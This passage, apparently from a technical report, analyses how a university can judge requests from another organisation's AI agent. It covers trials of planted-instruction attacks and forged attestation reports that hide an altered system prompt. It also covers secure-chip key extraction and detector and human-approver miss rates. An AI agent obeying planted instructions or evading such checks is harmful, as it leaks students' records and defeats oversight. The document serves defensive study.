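1. Researchers give the same agent the same job twice, such as assembling one student's file. In one run the letter is harmless, and in the other it contains a planted instruction. They keep only the pairs in which the agent followed the instruction.
2. A receiver gets the two requests separately, in random order among many others, with the credential and the sender's earlier requests. It has to admit or refuse each one before any data leaves.
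3. The attackers learn which requests the receiver refused, and rewrite their instructions.
4. The researchers repeat the test with more evidence each time, adding a provenance label, then an attestation report, then the agent's written reasoning.

The main result would be the share of manipulated requests that the receiver refuses while refusing no more than, say, 1% of sound ones. With 1,000 sound requests, a true false-refusal rate of 1% would lead the receiver to refuse about ten of them, give or take three, so a smaller test would be too imprecise to be of much use.

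The researchers should report attacks that require a different request to Birch separately from attacks that don't. If the attacker only wants the agent to copy the transcript somewhere after Birch has sent it, both requests in a pair can be identical, and the receiver then can't do better than chance from the requests alone. Including many such pairs would make every receiver seem unable to detect manipulation, and leaving them all out would make detection seem easier than it is. Pairs are informative when the attacker needs Birch to do something different, such as send another student's transcript or send it to a different recipient, and has a chance to make the request look normal.

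If receivers still caught most of those after several rounds of rewriting, Birch would have good reason to screen agents at the boundary. If their catch rate fell towards 1%, the supporters of judging the action alone would be right about requests, and step 4 would show whether any evidence Alder could send is worth asking for.

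## Whether the receiver can believe the evidence

All the evidence Alder could send Birch about its agent comes from a machine, a program or a person that Birch doesn't control. Alder's server reports on the software, Alder's monitor lists the agent's actions, and Alder's software attaches the provenance labels. Birch has to decide which of these sources to trust before the evidence is useful.

Supporters of attestation think secure hardware largely settles whether Birch can believe the evidence, because Birch can rely on a chip maker that has no stake in anybody's transcript. Sceptics reply that Birch still has to trust a party it can't check, and that anyone who extracts the right key from a chip can make false statements in the maker's name.

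### Who stands behind each statement

| Link in the chain | What Birch takes on trust | What a false statement would let through |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The key behind the report belongs to a genuine secure chip | Any software, on a machine with no protection |
| Host (Alder's server) | The measurements describe what is running now | An altered agent |
| Monitor | The list of the agent's actions is complete | A manipulated or straying agent whose worst actions are missing from the list |
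| Verifier | It checked the signature and compared the right values | Any agent whose evidence should have failed |
| Operator (Alder) | The versions it approved are safe | An agent that was badly set up from the start, with every hash matching |

A dishonest chip maker could do the widest damage. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that attestation's design would not stop a manufacturer and a spy agency from issuing valid attestations for a fake machine. Few spy agencies want transcripts, so Birch can probably accept that risk.

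Designers of verifiers usually assume the other links are sound. *TrustMee* (2026) describes a verifier that works only if no attacker controls the machine it runs on and nobody can make the secure hardware sign false measurements. Birch would be making the same two assumptions if it adopted such a verifier.

Alder could also mislead Birch by approving an unsafe program, without falsifying any measurement. Imamura explains in *Attestable Audit* (2026) that only the developer of private software can supply its approved hash.

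### A correctly signed false report

Alder's server is the link most likely to fail, because an intruder who breaks into Alder may gain control of it. Alder measures its agent with ordinary software on that server and keeps the attestation key there in a file. Suppose the intruder adds a line to the agent's system prompt telling it to copy every transcript to an outside address, then changes the measuring software so that it always returns the hash of the old prompt.

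Birch sends a nonce and gets this report, with the hashes shortened to four characters:

| Field | True value on Alder's server | Value in the report | Birch's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hash | 9e41 | 9e41 | Matches the approved value |
| Tools hash | 27b0 | 27b0 | Matches the approved value |
| System prompt hash | c58d | 3f16 | Matches the approved value |
| Nonce | 58213 | 58213 | Matches the number Birch sent |
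| Connection key hash | a702 | a702 | Matches this connection |

The signature is valid too. It proves that someone with Alder's attestation key signed these five values, and the intruder has the key. A stronger signature or a newer nonce wouldn't help, because the only false value is one Birch can't measure.

Nguyen and Husain acknowledge this limit in their own software package, which can detect unauthorised changes on a trustworthy host but not a false report from a compromised one. Their activity log also depends on the host. Anyone with the organisation's logging key could write a different history that passes every check. Even without the key, an intruder could delete the latest entries unnoticed, because nothing records how long the log should be. The intruder on Alder's server could likewise mark a request T after the agent had read the poisoned letter.

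Secure hardware should prevent the false report. If the prompt is hashed either by the chip or by code the chip has already measured, and the signing key never leaves the chip, the report will contain c58d and Birch will refuse. Birch's confidence then depends on whether the key stays in the chip.

### Attacks on secure chips

In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company announced that they had extracted such a key. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the work. The team attacked Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the trusted execution environments on current server processors. These processors encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always becomes the same scrambled text. By watching the traffic between processor and memory, the team could recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them.

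An earlier estimate put the cost of equipment for this attack at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts. They needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes.

The team extracted the key that certifies attestation-signing keys from an Intel machine with Intel's fully trusted, up-to-date status. With that key, they could sign a report describing any software they liked, running on any computer without protection. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from one computer as if it came from another, which let them run AI workloads outside the protected environment and still pass the check. On AMD's newest chips, they took a program's signing key from inside a protected virtual machine, the kind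 of place where Alder might keep its agent's private key.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe an attack called BadFuse that needs no physical access. It defeats a safeguard in AMD's SEV-SNP that should stop a server with old, flawed firmware from passing as an updated one. Each chip has a root secret, and the chip derives the secret for firmware version v by hashing the root repeatedly. Simplified to one layer of firmware:

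secret(v) = H applied (255 − v) times to the root.

Someone with the secret for version 4 can hash it once to get the secret for version 3, but nobody can go from version 3 to version 4, so breaking old firmware shouldn't help anyone imitate new firmware. But Shen and Qin extracted the root itself from a chip in AMD's EPYC Milan series, which let them forge reports for every version. They needed control of the server's software and firmware, which an intruder can sometimes get over a network.

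| Attack | Access needed | Products affected | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM (2025) | Physical | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon; Battering RAM also affects AMD SEV-SNP on servers with older DDR4 memory | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5, NVIDIA's GPU attestation | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
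| BadFuse (2026) | Control of software and firmware | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | AMD: no action necessary |

"Out of scope" means that the maker never promised to resist that kind of attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a short announcement, calls physical attacks out of scope. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that AMD took the same position and planned no fix. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem and was reportedly preparing a statement. Intel also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that no update could change how existing processors encrypt memory.

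AMD did nothing about BadFuse because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. AMD patched that flaw in 2021, but Shen and Qin's attacker can put the older firmware back, so the patch doesn't protect the root secret. Birch could refuse reports from Milan chips. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, AMD certifies each family of chips with a separate key, so the certificates should show which family a report came from.

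The makers' position on physical attacks is reasonable for a company whose servers sit in a guarded data centre, but it is much less reassuring to Birch, which has never seen Alder's server. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) notes that attestation authenticates the platform but gives no details of its surroundings. A chip on a thief's desk can produce a report as valid as one from a chip in Alder's locked server room.

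Without entering Alder's building, a thief who has copied the agent's private key could buy a server, extract that server's attestation key, and sign a report that lists all of Alder's approved hashes. If Birch accepts reports from any genuine Intel chip, it would admit the thief.

### Vouching for the place as well as the chip

One remedy is for an organisation to certify which chips it keeps under guard. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, describes a version that would work like this for Alder:

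1. Alder, or the cloud company that runs its server, reads the processor's unique number from evidence the chip maker has signed.
2. It signs a certificate stating that this number belongs to one of its machines.
3. Birch checks the attestation report as usual, then compares the chip number behind the report with the number in the certificate.

The thief who extracts a key from a purchased server fails at step 3, because the maker's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from. Even a report forged with the key traces back to the wrong chip number.

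Sakurai measured about 5 extra milliseconds per check. An older design, in *Proof of Cloud* (2025), adds a separate security chip that the data centre certifies. Sakurai cites delays of 300 to 550 milliseconds for getting a signed statement from that chip. AMD and Intel offer cloud companies similar endorsements, but each covers only its own processors. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. New entries need a majority vote and costly checks, which can include members visiting the machine.

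All of these still require Birch to trust whoever guards the building. If Alder certifies its own server, a dishonest technician there could still carry out the physical attack, and the number would match. A large cloud company has less reason to cheat for a transcript. In its *T-time attack analysis*, the blockchain company Flashbots openly relies on this kind of trust. It judged its products safe from a timing attack on Intel TDX because it trusts its cloud providers not to tamper with the software that runs its virtual machines.

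Certifying the location doesn't address BadFuse either, because an intruder who extracts the root secret from Alder's own chip over the network also has the right chip number. Alder would have to discover the intrusion and then revoke the certificate. Sakurai's design does let Alder revoke it without waiting for the chip maker.

### When Alder won't show its files

Alder may not want to hand over even accurate evidence. The system prompt might reveal how Alder ranks applicants, and the agent's logs contain other students' records. OpenAI withheld most of its agents' transcripts from publication after the Hugging Face attack. Nguyen and Husain add that certificates and audit logs can reveal which organisations deal with one another and how often.

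Sending hashes instead of the contents does not hide contents that can be guessed. If a log entry is the hash of a four-digit student number, anyone can hash all 10,000 possible numbers and see which one matches. Imamura's design likewise relies on the hidden material being too varied to guess. Adding a long random value to the student number before hashing would prevent this guessing, but Birch would then learn nothing from the hash until Alder revealed both the number and the random value.

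The simplest answer is for a third party that both universities trust to read the prompt and logs and give Birch only a verdict. If the third party only has to check an attestation report, the delay is small. Sakurai's percentages imply that a check took about 14 milliseconds on the tester's own machine and about 120 milliseconds with Microsoft's online verifier, though the two tests used different Intel technologies. Reading a prompt for hidden dangers would take far longer. Birch would have to assume that the third party is honest, competent and uncompromised, and Alder would have to let it see everything.

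### Proving a property instead of revealing the code

Property-based attestation gives Birch a fact about a file without the file. Birch doesn't need the weights of Alder's model, for instance, if it can learn how well that model resists planted instructions. In Imamura's design, this would take four steps:

1. A public auditing program runs in secure hardware and receives the private model file.
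2. The program runs a test whose settings are also public, such as a benchmark of injection attacks.
3. The hardware signs a statement that contains the file's hash, the test settings and the score.
4. When Alder's agent asks for a transcript, its attestation report contains the hash of the model it is running. Birch checks that this is the hash in the signed statement.

One audit can serve many requests. If someone finds a flaw in the hardware that signed it, the maker revokes the hardware's approval and Alder has to run the audit again.

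The prototype is much simpler than the example. Imamura checked a Python script's syntax, ran a standard security scanner on it inside an Intel chip, and got a signed result. Imamura expects the hardware to add only a constant factor to the running time but gives no timings, and hasn't tested a language model this way.

Alder also chooses which results to show. If a weak model has a 5% chance of passing each version of a test by luck, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent versions (1 − 0.95²⁰). Imamura therefore advises receivers to specify the test themselves. Even then, a good score on fixed attacks can mean little, as Nasr and colleagues showed with adaptive attacks.

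The audit depends on secure hardware, and a developer with physical access to that hardware could forge the result. Imamura recommends running audits on a neutral party's machines, preferably in a cloud data centre. Alder would then have to trust the neutral party not to spy on its model. Intel's announcement *TDXRay* (2026) discusses research in which a malicious cloud host could infer data from supposedly confidential machines. Intel says careful programming inside the machine can prevent this.

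A zero-knowledge proof would remove the chip maker from the chain. It is a calculation that lets Alder convince Birch that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. The statement has the form

there is a w for which φ(x, w) is true,

where x is public, w is secret, and φ is a test that both sides have agreed on. For the system prompt, x could be its hash and w the prompt itself. The test φ could be that w has the hash x and contains no outside email address. Nguyen and Husain mention a system called BAID that uses such proofs to establish which program an agent runs.

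The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make a proof. This generally grows with the calculation being proved, and Imamura argues that it rules out proofs about anything as heavy as testing a model on graphics processors. However, Imamura didn't time any proofs. Some efficient kinds of proof also need several parties to set up the system together, and Birch would have to trust that setup.

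The proof in the example also doesn't show whether the agent is using the prompt with hash x, so Birch would still need evidence about the running system. It wouldn't help with the poisoned letter either, because even a proof that the model had run correctly on its input would be valid if that input included the letter.

### What imperfect evidence is worth

Hardware evidence makes impersonation harder even if it can be forged. If the receiver doesn't require it, an intruder who copies one file from Alder's server can impersonate the agent from anywhere. Forging the evidence takes a vulnerable chip, some skill, and often physical access to the chip, and few people would spend $1,000 and several weeks on that to steal one transcript.

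However, if one extracted key works at every university that accepts any genuine chip, a thief who takes 10,000 transcripts pays only ten cents per transcript for the equipment. This alone justifies the 5 milliseconds it takes to tie reports to certified machines.

The case against relying on such evidence is that people stop looking for problems once a check has passed. According to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), companies large and small have made exaggerated promises about secure hardware. Chuang and colleagues found many applications that used this hardware to avoid trusting whoever ran the machine, even though its manufacturers had left physical security to that operator. They obtained the master key of one such application, Secret, a blockchain network for private contracts. After the announcement, Secret Labs told users that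 neither data nor funds were at risk.

Birch could make the same mistake with agents. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 agents that contact it are compromised, 8 by something they read and 2 by altered software. If attackers can forge a report for one altered agent in ten, attestation removes 1.8 of the 10 on average. The remaining 8.2 arrive with valid reports. If Birch then skipped its check on where the transcript is going, it would be worse off than with no attestation. If instead 2 were compromised by something they read and 8 by altered software, attestation would remove 7.2, so its value depends heavily on which attacks Birch faces.

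### Testing with a dishonest host

Nobody has good figures for how often a receiver would accept a false report from another organisation. Nguyen and Husain's simulation included no dishonest host, and they leave trials with independently run organisations to future work. The researchers who attacked chips showed what is possible, but they chose the machines and weren't trying to fool a receiver that also checked location, permissions and past requests.

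A useful trial would give an independent team control of some of the hosts without telling the receivers which. The team would have only remote control of the server's software in one group, and would also have physical possession of a genuine chip in another. The receivers would get a mix of honest and false reports, and the organisers would count the false reports the receivers accepted and the honest ones they refused. If a receiver accepted none of 300 independent false reports, it would probably accept fewer than 1% of false reports from attacks of that kind.

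Results for the two groups should be reported separately. A system that stops every remote intruder but fails against someone with physical access to the chip would still be valuable to Birch, provided it also checks where the chip is. The organisers should also announce a flaw in one family of chips partway through and time how long each receiver keeps accepting reports from those chips. AMD's reply to BadFuse suggests that receivers can't rely on the chip maker to decide for them whether to stop.

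## How much evidence is enough for a given request

Birch can't be certain that Alder's agent is sound, because reports can be false and detectors miss attacks. Birch still has to answer each request, so it needs a way to decide how much doubt it can accept.

Some designers would turn all the evidence into a score and admit the agent if the score is high enough. Others would use only fixed conditions that a request either meets or fails. Li and colleagues, who built AEGIS, prefer fixed conditions because classifiers always produce some false alarms and some misses. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from an association of AI developers, treats fixed controls as essential. But it warns that using them alone may reduce agents' usefulness too much, so developers may want to add classifiers.

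### Two kinds of trust algorithm

A policy engine decides whether to grant access using what NIST calls a trust algorithm. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition set for the resource. A score-based algorithm weights each source of evidence, adds up the results, and compares the total with the resource's threshold.

Suppose Birch admits any agent that scores at least 70 points, giving 40 for a valid attestation report and 20 each for a familiar network address, a normal number of requests and a T label. An agent that has read the poisoned letter loses the 20 points for the label but still gets in with 80. If Birch required the T label, it would refuse this agent, but also every honest agent that had read a harmless letter.

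A score lets good evidence in one place make up for bad evidence in another. That is reasonable for an unfamiliar address, which often has an innocent explanation, but not for the student's permission. However well Alder's agent behaves, it has no right to a transcript the student hasn't agreed to send. Birch could therefore make the student's permission and the recipient conditions that every request must meet, and score the rest.

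NIST also distinguishes singular algorithms, which evaluate each request by itself, from contextual ones, which also use the requester's recent history. In its example, a personnel employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day suddenly opens more than 100. Each request is within the employee's role, so only a contextual algorithm would detect the change. NIST prefers contextual algorithms where the infrastructure allows them, though they require the policy engine to keep records on every requester. It also expects a tuning period during which the system refuses some legitimate requests.

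### The threshold

NIST leaves the thresholds to each organisation, but Birch can derive one from what its mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that the agent is compromised, C the cost of refusing a sound agent, and L the loss from admitting a compromised one. Admitting the agent has an expected cost of p × L, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Birch should refuse when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L).

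Suppose Birch gets 100,000 requests, of which 1 in 1,000 comes from a compromised agent. Its detector catches 90% of compromised agents and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones.

| | Compromised | Sound | Chance that the agent is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 90 / 1,089 = 8.3% |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 10 / 98,911 = 0.01% |

More than nine in ten alarms are false.

Now suppose refusing a sound agent costs $1 and admitting a compromised one to a certain record costs $2,000. The threshold is then 1/2,001, or about 0.05%. Without the detector, every request has a 0.1% chance of coming from a compromised agent, so Birch should refuse them all and handle them some other way. With the detector, the chance drops to 0.01% for unflagged requests, so Birch can admit those.

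If the loss is only $5, perhaps because the agent is asking whether a student is enrolled, the threshold is 1/6, or 16.7%. Birch should then admit the agent even after an alarm.

An attacker who adapts to the detector can reverse the decision for the $2,000 record. If detection falls to 30%, 70 compromised agents go unflagged, and the chance for an unflagged request rises to 0.07%. That is above the threshold, so Birch should go back to refusing everything. The total costs for all 100,000 requests show the same result:

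| Policy | $2,000 loss, 90% detection | $2,000 loss, 30% detection | $5 loss, 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | $200,000 | $200,000 | $500 |
| Refuse everything | $99,900 | $99,900 | $99,900 |
| Refuse flagged requests only | $20,999 | $140,999 | $1,049 |

Birch should rely on the detector for the $2,000 record only if it catches at least about 51% of compromised agents. For the $5 request, acting on the detector's alarms more than doubles the cost.

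The 1 in 1,000 is the least reliable number in the calculation. Birch can't count the compromised agents it admitted without noticing, and attackers may send more once an attack works. If the true figure were 1 in 10,000, Birch could admit every request for the $2,000 record without a detector. Birch may also set L too low, because the student suffers most of the harm from a leak, while Birch's staff deal with the complaints about refusals.

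If the chance that the agent is compromised is 1 in 1,000, Birch can admit every request without a detector as long as admitting a compromised agent would lose less than $999. Limiting what the agent can obtain may therefore be cheaper than gathering more evidence about it.

### Choosing how sensitive the detector should be

The threshold also affects how readily the detector should raise an alarm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for one such detector. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and in auto mode a language model checks the agent's riskier actions so that the user doesn't have to. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. When a slower second stage rechecked every action the first had flagged, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%.

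If Birch's detector had these error rates, using the first stage alone would be cheaper for losses above about $780, and using both stages would be cheaper below that. A system that guards both grades and the course catalogue therefore shouldn't use the same setting for both.

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A fixed condition that specifies the permitted action avoids this mistake.

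Small tests can also make a detector look better than it is. AEGIS raised no alarms over 42 harmless actions. If its true false-alarm rate is f and the actions are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − f)⁴². Setting this equal to 5% gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/42) ≈ 0.069.

A detector with a 7% false-alarm rate would still pass the test one time in twenty. If the actions within each of the test's six workflows tend to be flagged or cleared together, the test provides closer to six independent observations than 42, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of 39% on the false-alarm rate. Even at 7%, the chance of compromise after an alarm in Birch's example would be 1.3% instead of 8.3%.

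### Signals with the same cause

If Birch has several detectors, it may want to combine their results. The usual method works with odds:

odds after a signal = odds before × (chance of the signal if compromised / chance of the signal if sound).

The odds that the agent is compromised start at 1 to 999. An alarm is 90 times as likely from a compromised agent as from a sound one (90% / 1%), so the odds become 90 to 999, which is the 8.3% probability in the table. If a second detector with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first's, Birch can multiply the odds by 90 again, which raises the probability to 89%.

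But if the second detector is a copy of the first, it always gives the same result, and the probability stays at 8.3%. Real detectors are usually somewhere in between. On the day of Alder's application deadline, for instance, its agent might send an unusual number of requests at an unusual hour. That would set off both a volume alarm and a timing alarm for the same innocent reason.

Birch should therefore measure the second detector on requests that the first has already flagged. Suppose that among these, it flags 95% of the compromised agents and 50% of the uncompromised ones. The second alarm then multiplies the odds by 1.9 instead of 90, and the probability that the agent is compromised is about 15%.

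Simply adding up alarms to get a score is the same mistake. In Li and colleagues' simulation, one attack using a compromised tool triggered seven separate findings. A badly written profile could likewise make a harmless job break several rules at once.

The absence of alerts from several detectors can be as misleading as the absence of alerts from one. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks. Anthropic says that the two layers of auto mode "compound". One layer scans what the agent reads. The other judges the agent's actions without seeing that material, so text planted in it can't reach the second layer directly. This is a good reason to expect some independence, but Anthropic doesn't report how often an attack gets past both layers. An instruction that looks like an ordinary part of the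 user's task might get past both.

### When to ask for more

A step-up check is worthwhile only if its result could change Birch's decision. For the $5 request, Birch would admit the agent even after an alarm, so checking further would waste time.

The check also needs evidence from a different source. A fresh attestation report after the poisoned letter would only confirm again that the software is unaltered. Asking the agent to justify its request would not help either. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from its classifier's input because the agent might argue the classifier into a bad decision. Birch could instead ask the student, on its own website, whether she wants this transcript sent to this recipient.

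Missing evidence is a common reason to ask a person. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that returns "unknown" rather than "allowed" or "violation" when its records are incomplete. When Hossain and colleagues removed some of the records and had the system block every unknown, agents completed only 77% of their harmless jobs. The researchers suggest sending such cases to a person, with a statement of what is missing. Birch could do the same when a request arrives without an attestation report. If it treated a missing report as harmless, an attacker could get in by leaving the report out.

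### What approvers catch

A person's approval is evidence too, and its value depends on how often people approve requests they should refuse. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Many were harmless-looking steps that completed something the user had forbidden, such as sending an auditor a file that contained raw invoices when the user had allowed only totals. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

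| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it better may have helped further, but the interval around the estimated gain of 7.9 percentage points runs from a loss of 3.8 to a gain of 19.7.

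Birch can use these rates to work out what an approval is worth. A flagged request has an 8.3% chance of compromise. If the possible loss is $20, the threshold is 4.8%, so Birch would normally refuse. Approval from someone who saw only the short description lowers the chance to 5.1%, which is still too high. Approval from someone who saw the arranged facts lowers it to 2.5%, so Birch can admit the agent. Compared with refusing every flagged request, using this second kind of review saves about 39 cents per check and takes about half a minute of the reviewer's time.

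For the $2,000 record, 2.5% is still about 50 times the threshold. An approval would justify admission only if the reviewer let through fewer than about 1 in 200 compromised requests. None of the groups in the study came close to that rate, so Birch should refuse flagged requests for that record even if a reviewer would approve them.

### Approval fatigue

Approvers at work have less reason to stay alert than volunteers who see an unsafe request every other time, because they see far fewer unsafe requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers did programming tasks and approved the agent's commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto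 mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. The comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands each side would have blocked. Still, a fall from 17% to 5% within a session is hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

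The study also offers a rare check on whether human and automated errors are independent. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers caught 6 of those, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. A person who reviews what a classifier has already passed may therefore add less protection than their overall catch rate suggests.

Anthropic reports that in normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, and the rejected plans show that users push back when they can see what they are being asked to accept. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and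 in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep working, and not necessarily from greater trust in the agent. A contextual algorithm at Birch therefore shouldn't count a long run of approvals as proof of good conduct.

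Asking people to approve fewer actions doesn't by itself make them better at rejecting excessive ones. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the excessive ones. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and chose "ask" for 81% of them. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

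Fatigue can't explain that result, because the group with fewer prompts did worse. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, and because that group's own rules determined what they were asked. Some of the excessive actions also looked helpful. For example, 88% of the participants who decided on every action let the agent phone the airport, though nobody had asked it to.

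A manipulated agent's request can look helpful. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised, and only 8.6% noticed an attack. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and gave people something quick to verify. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people working with a programming agent readily noticed visible failures but often missed hidden defects while feeling confident.

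### Choosing the approver and the moment

Birch could send flagged requests to a clerk in its records office. In the worked example, the clerk would see 1,089 of them, with about 11 false alarms for every real one, and would soon get used to approving them. The student would see perhaps one prompt for each application, and she knows where she has applied.

The approval also has to come before the transcript leaves, because Birch can't take it back. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for placing confirmations partway through a long job, which weighs the time spent checking against the time spent redoing work after a mistake. In a test with 48 people, these confirmations cut the time to finish by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. But the model assumes that people can correct a mistake by redoing the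 work, which isn't true of a transcript that has already been sent.

Birch can also measure how well its approvers detect false requests. Like Anthropic's researchers, it could occasionally insert a false request that approvers ought to refuse, and make sure that approving it releases nothing. Clerks could be tested regularly, but students would have to agree first. If approvers start missing more of these requests, Birch should stop treating an approval as enough for its more sensitive records.
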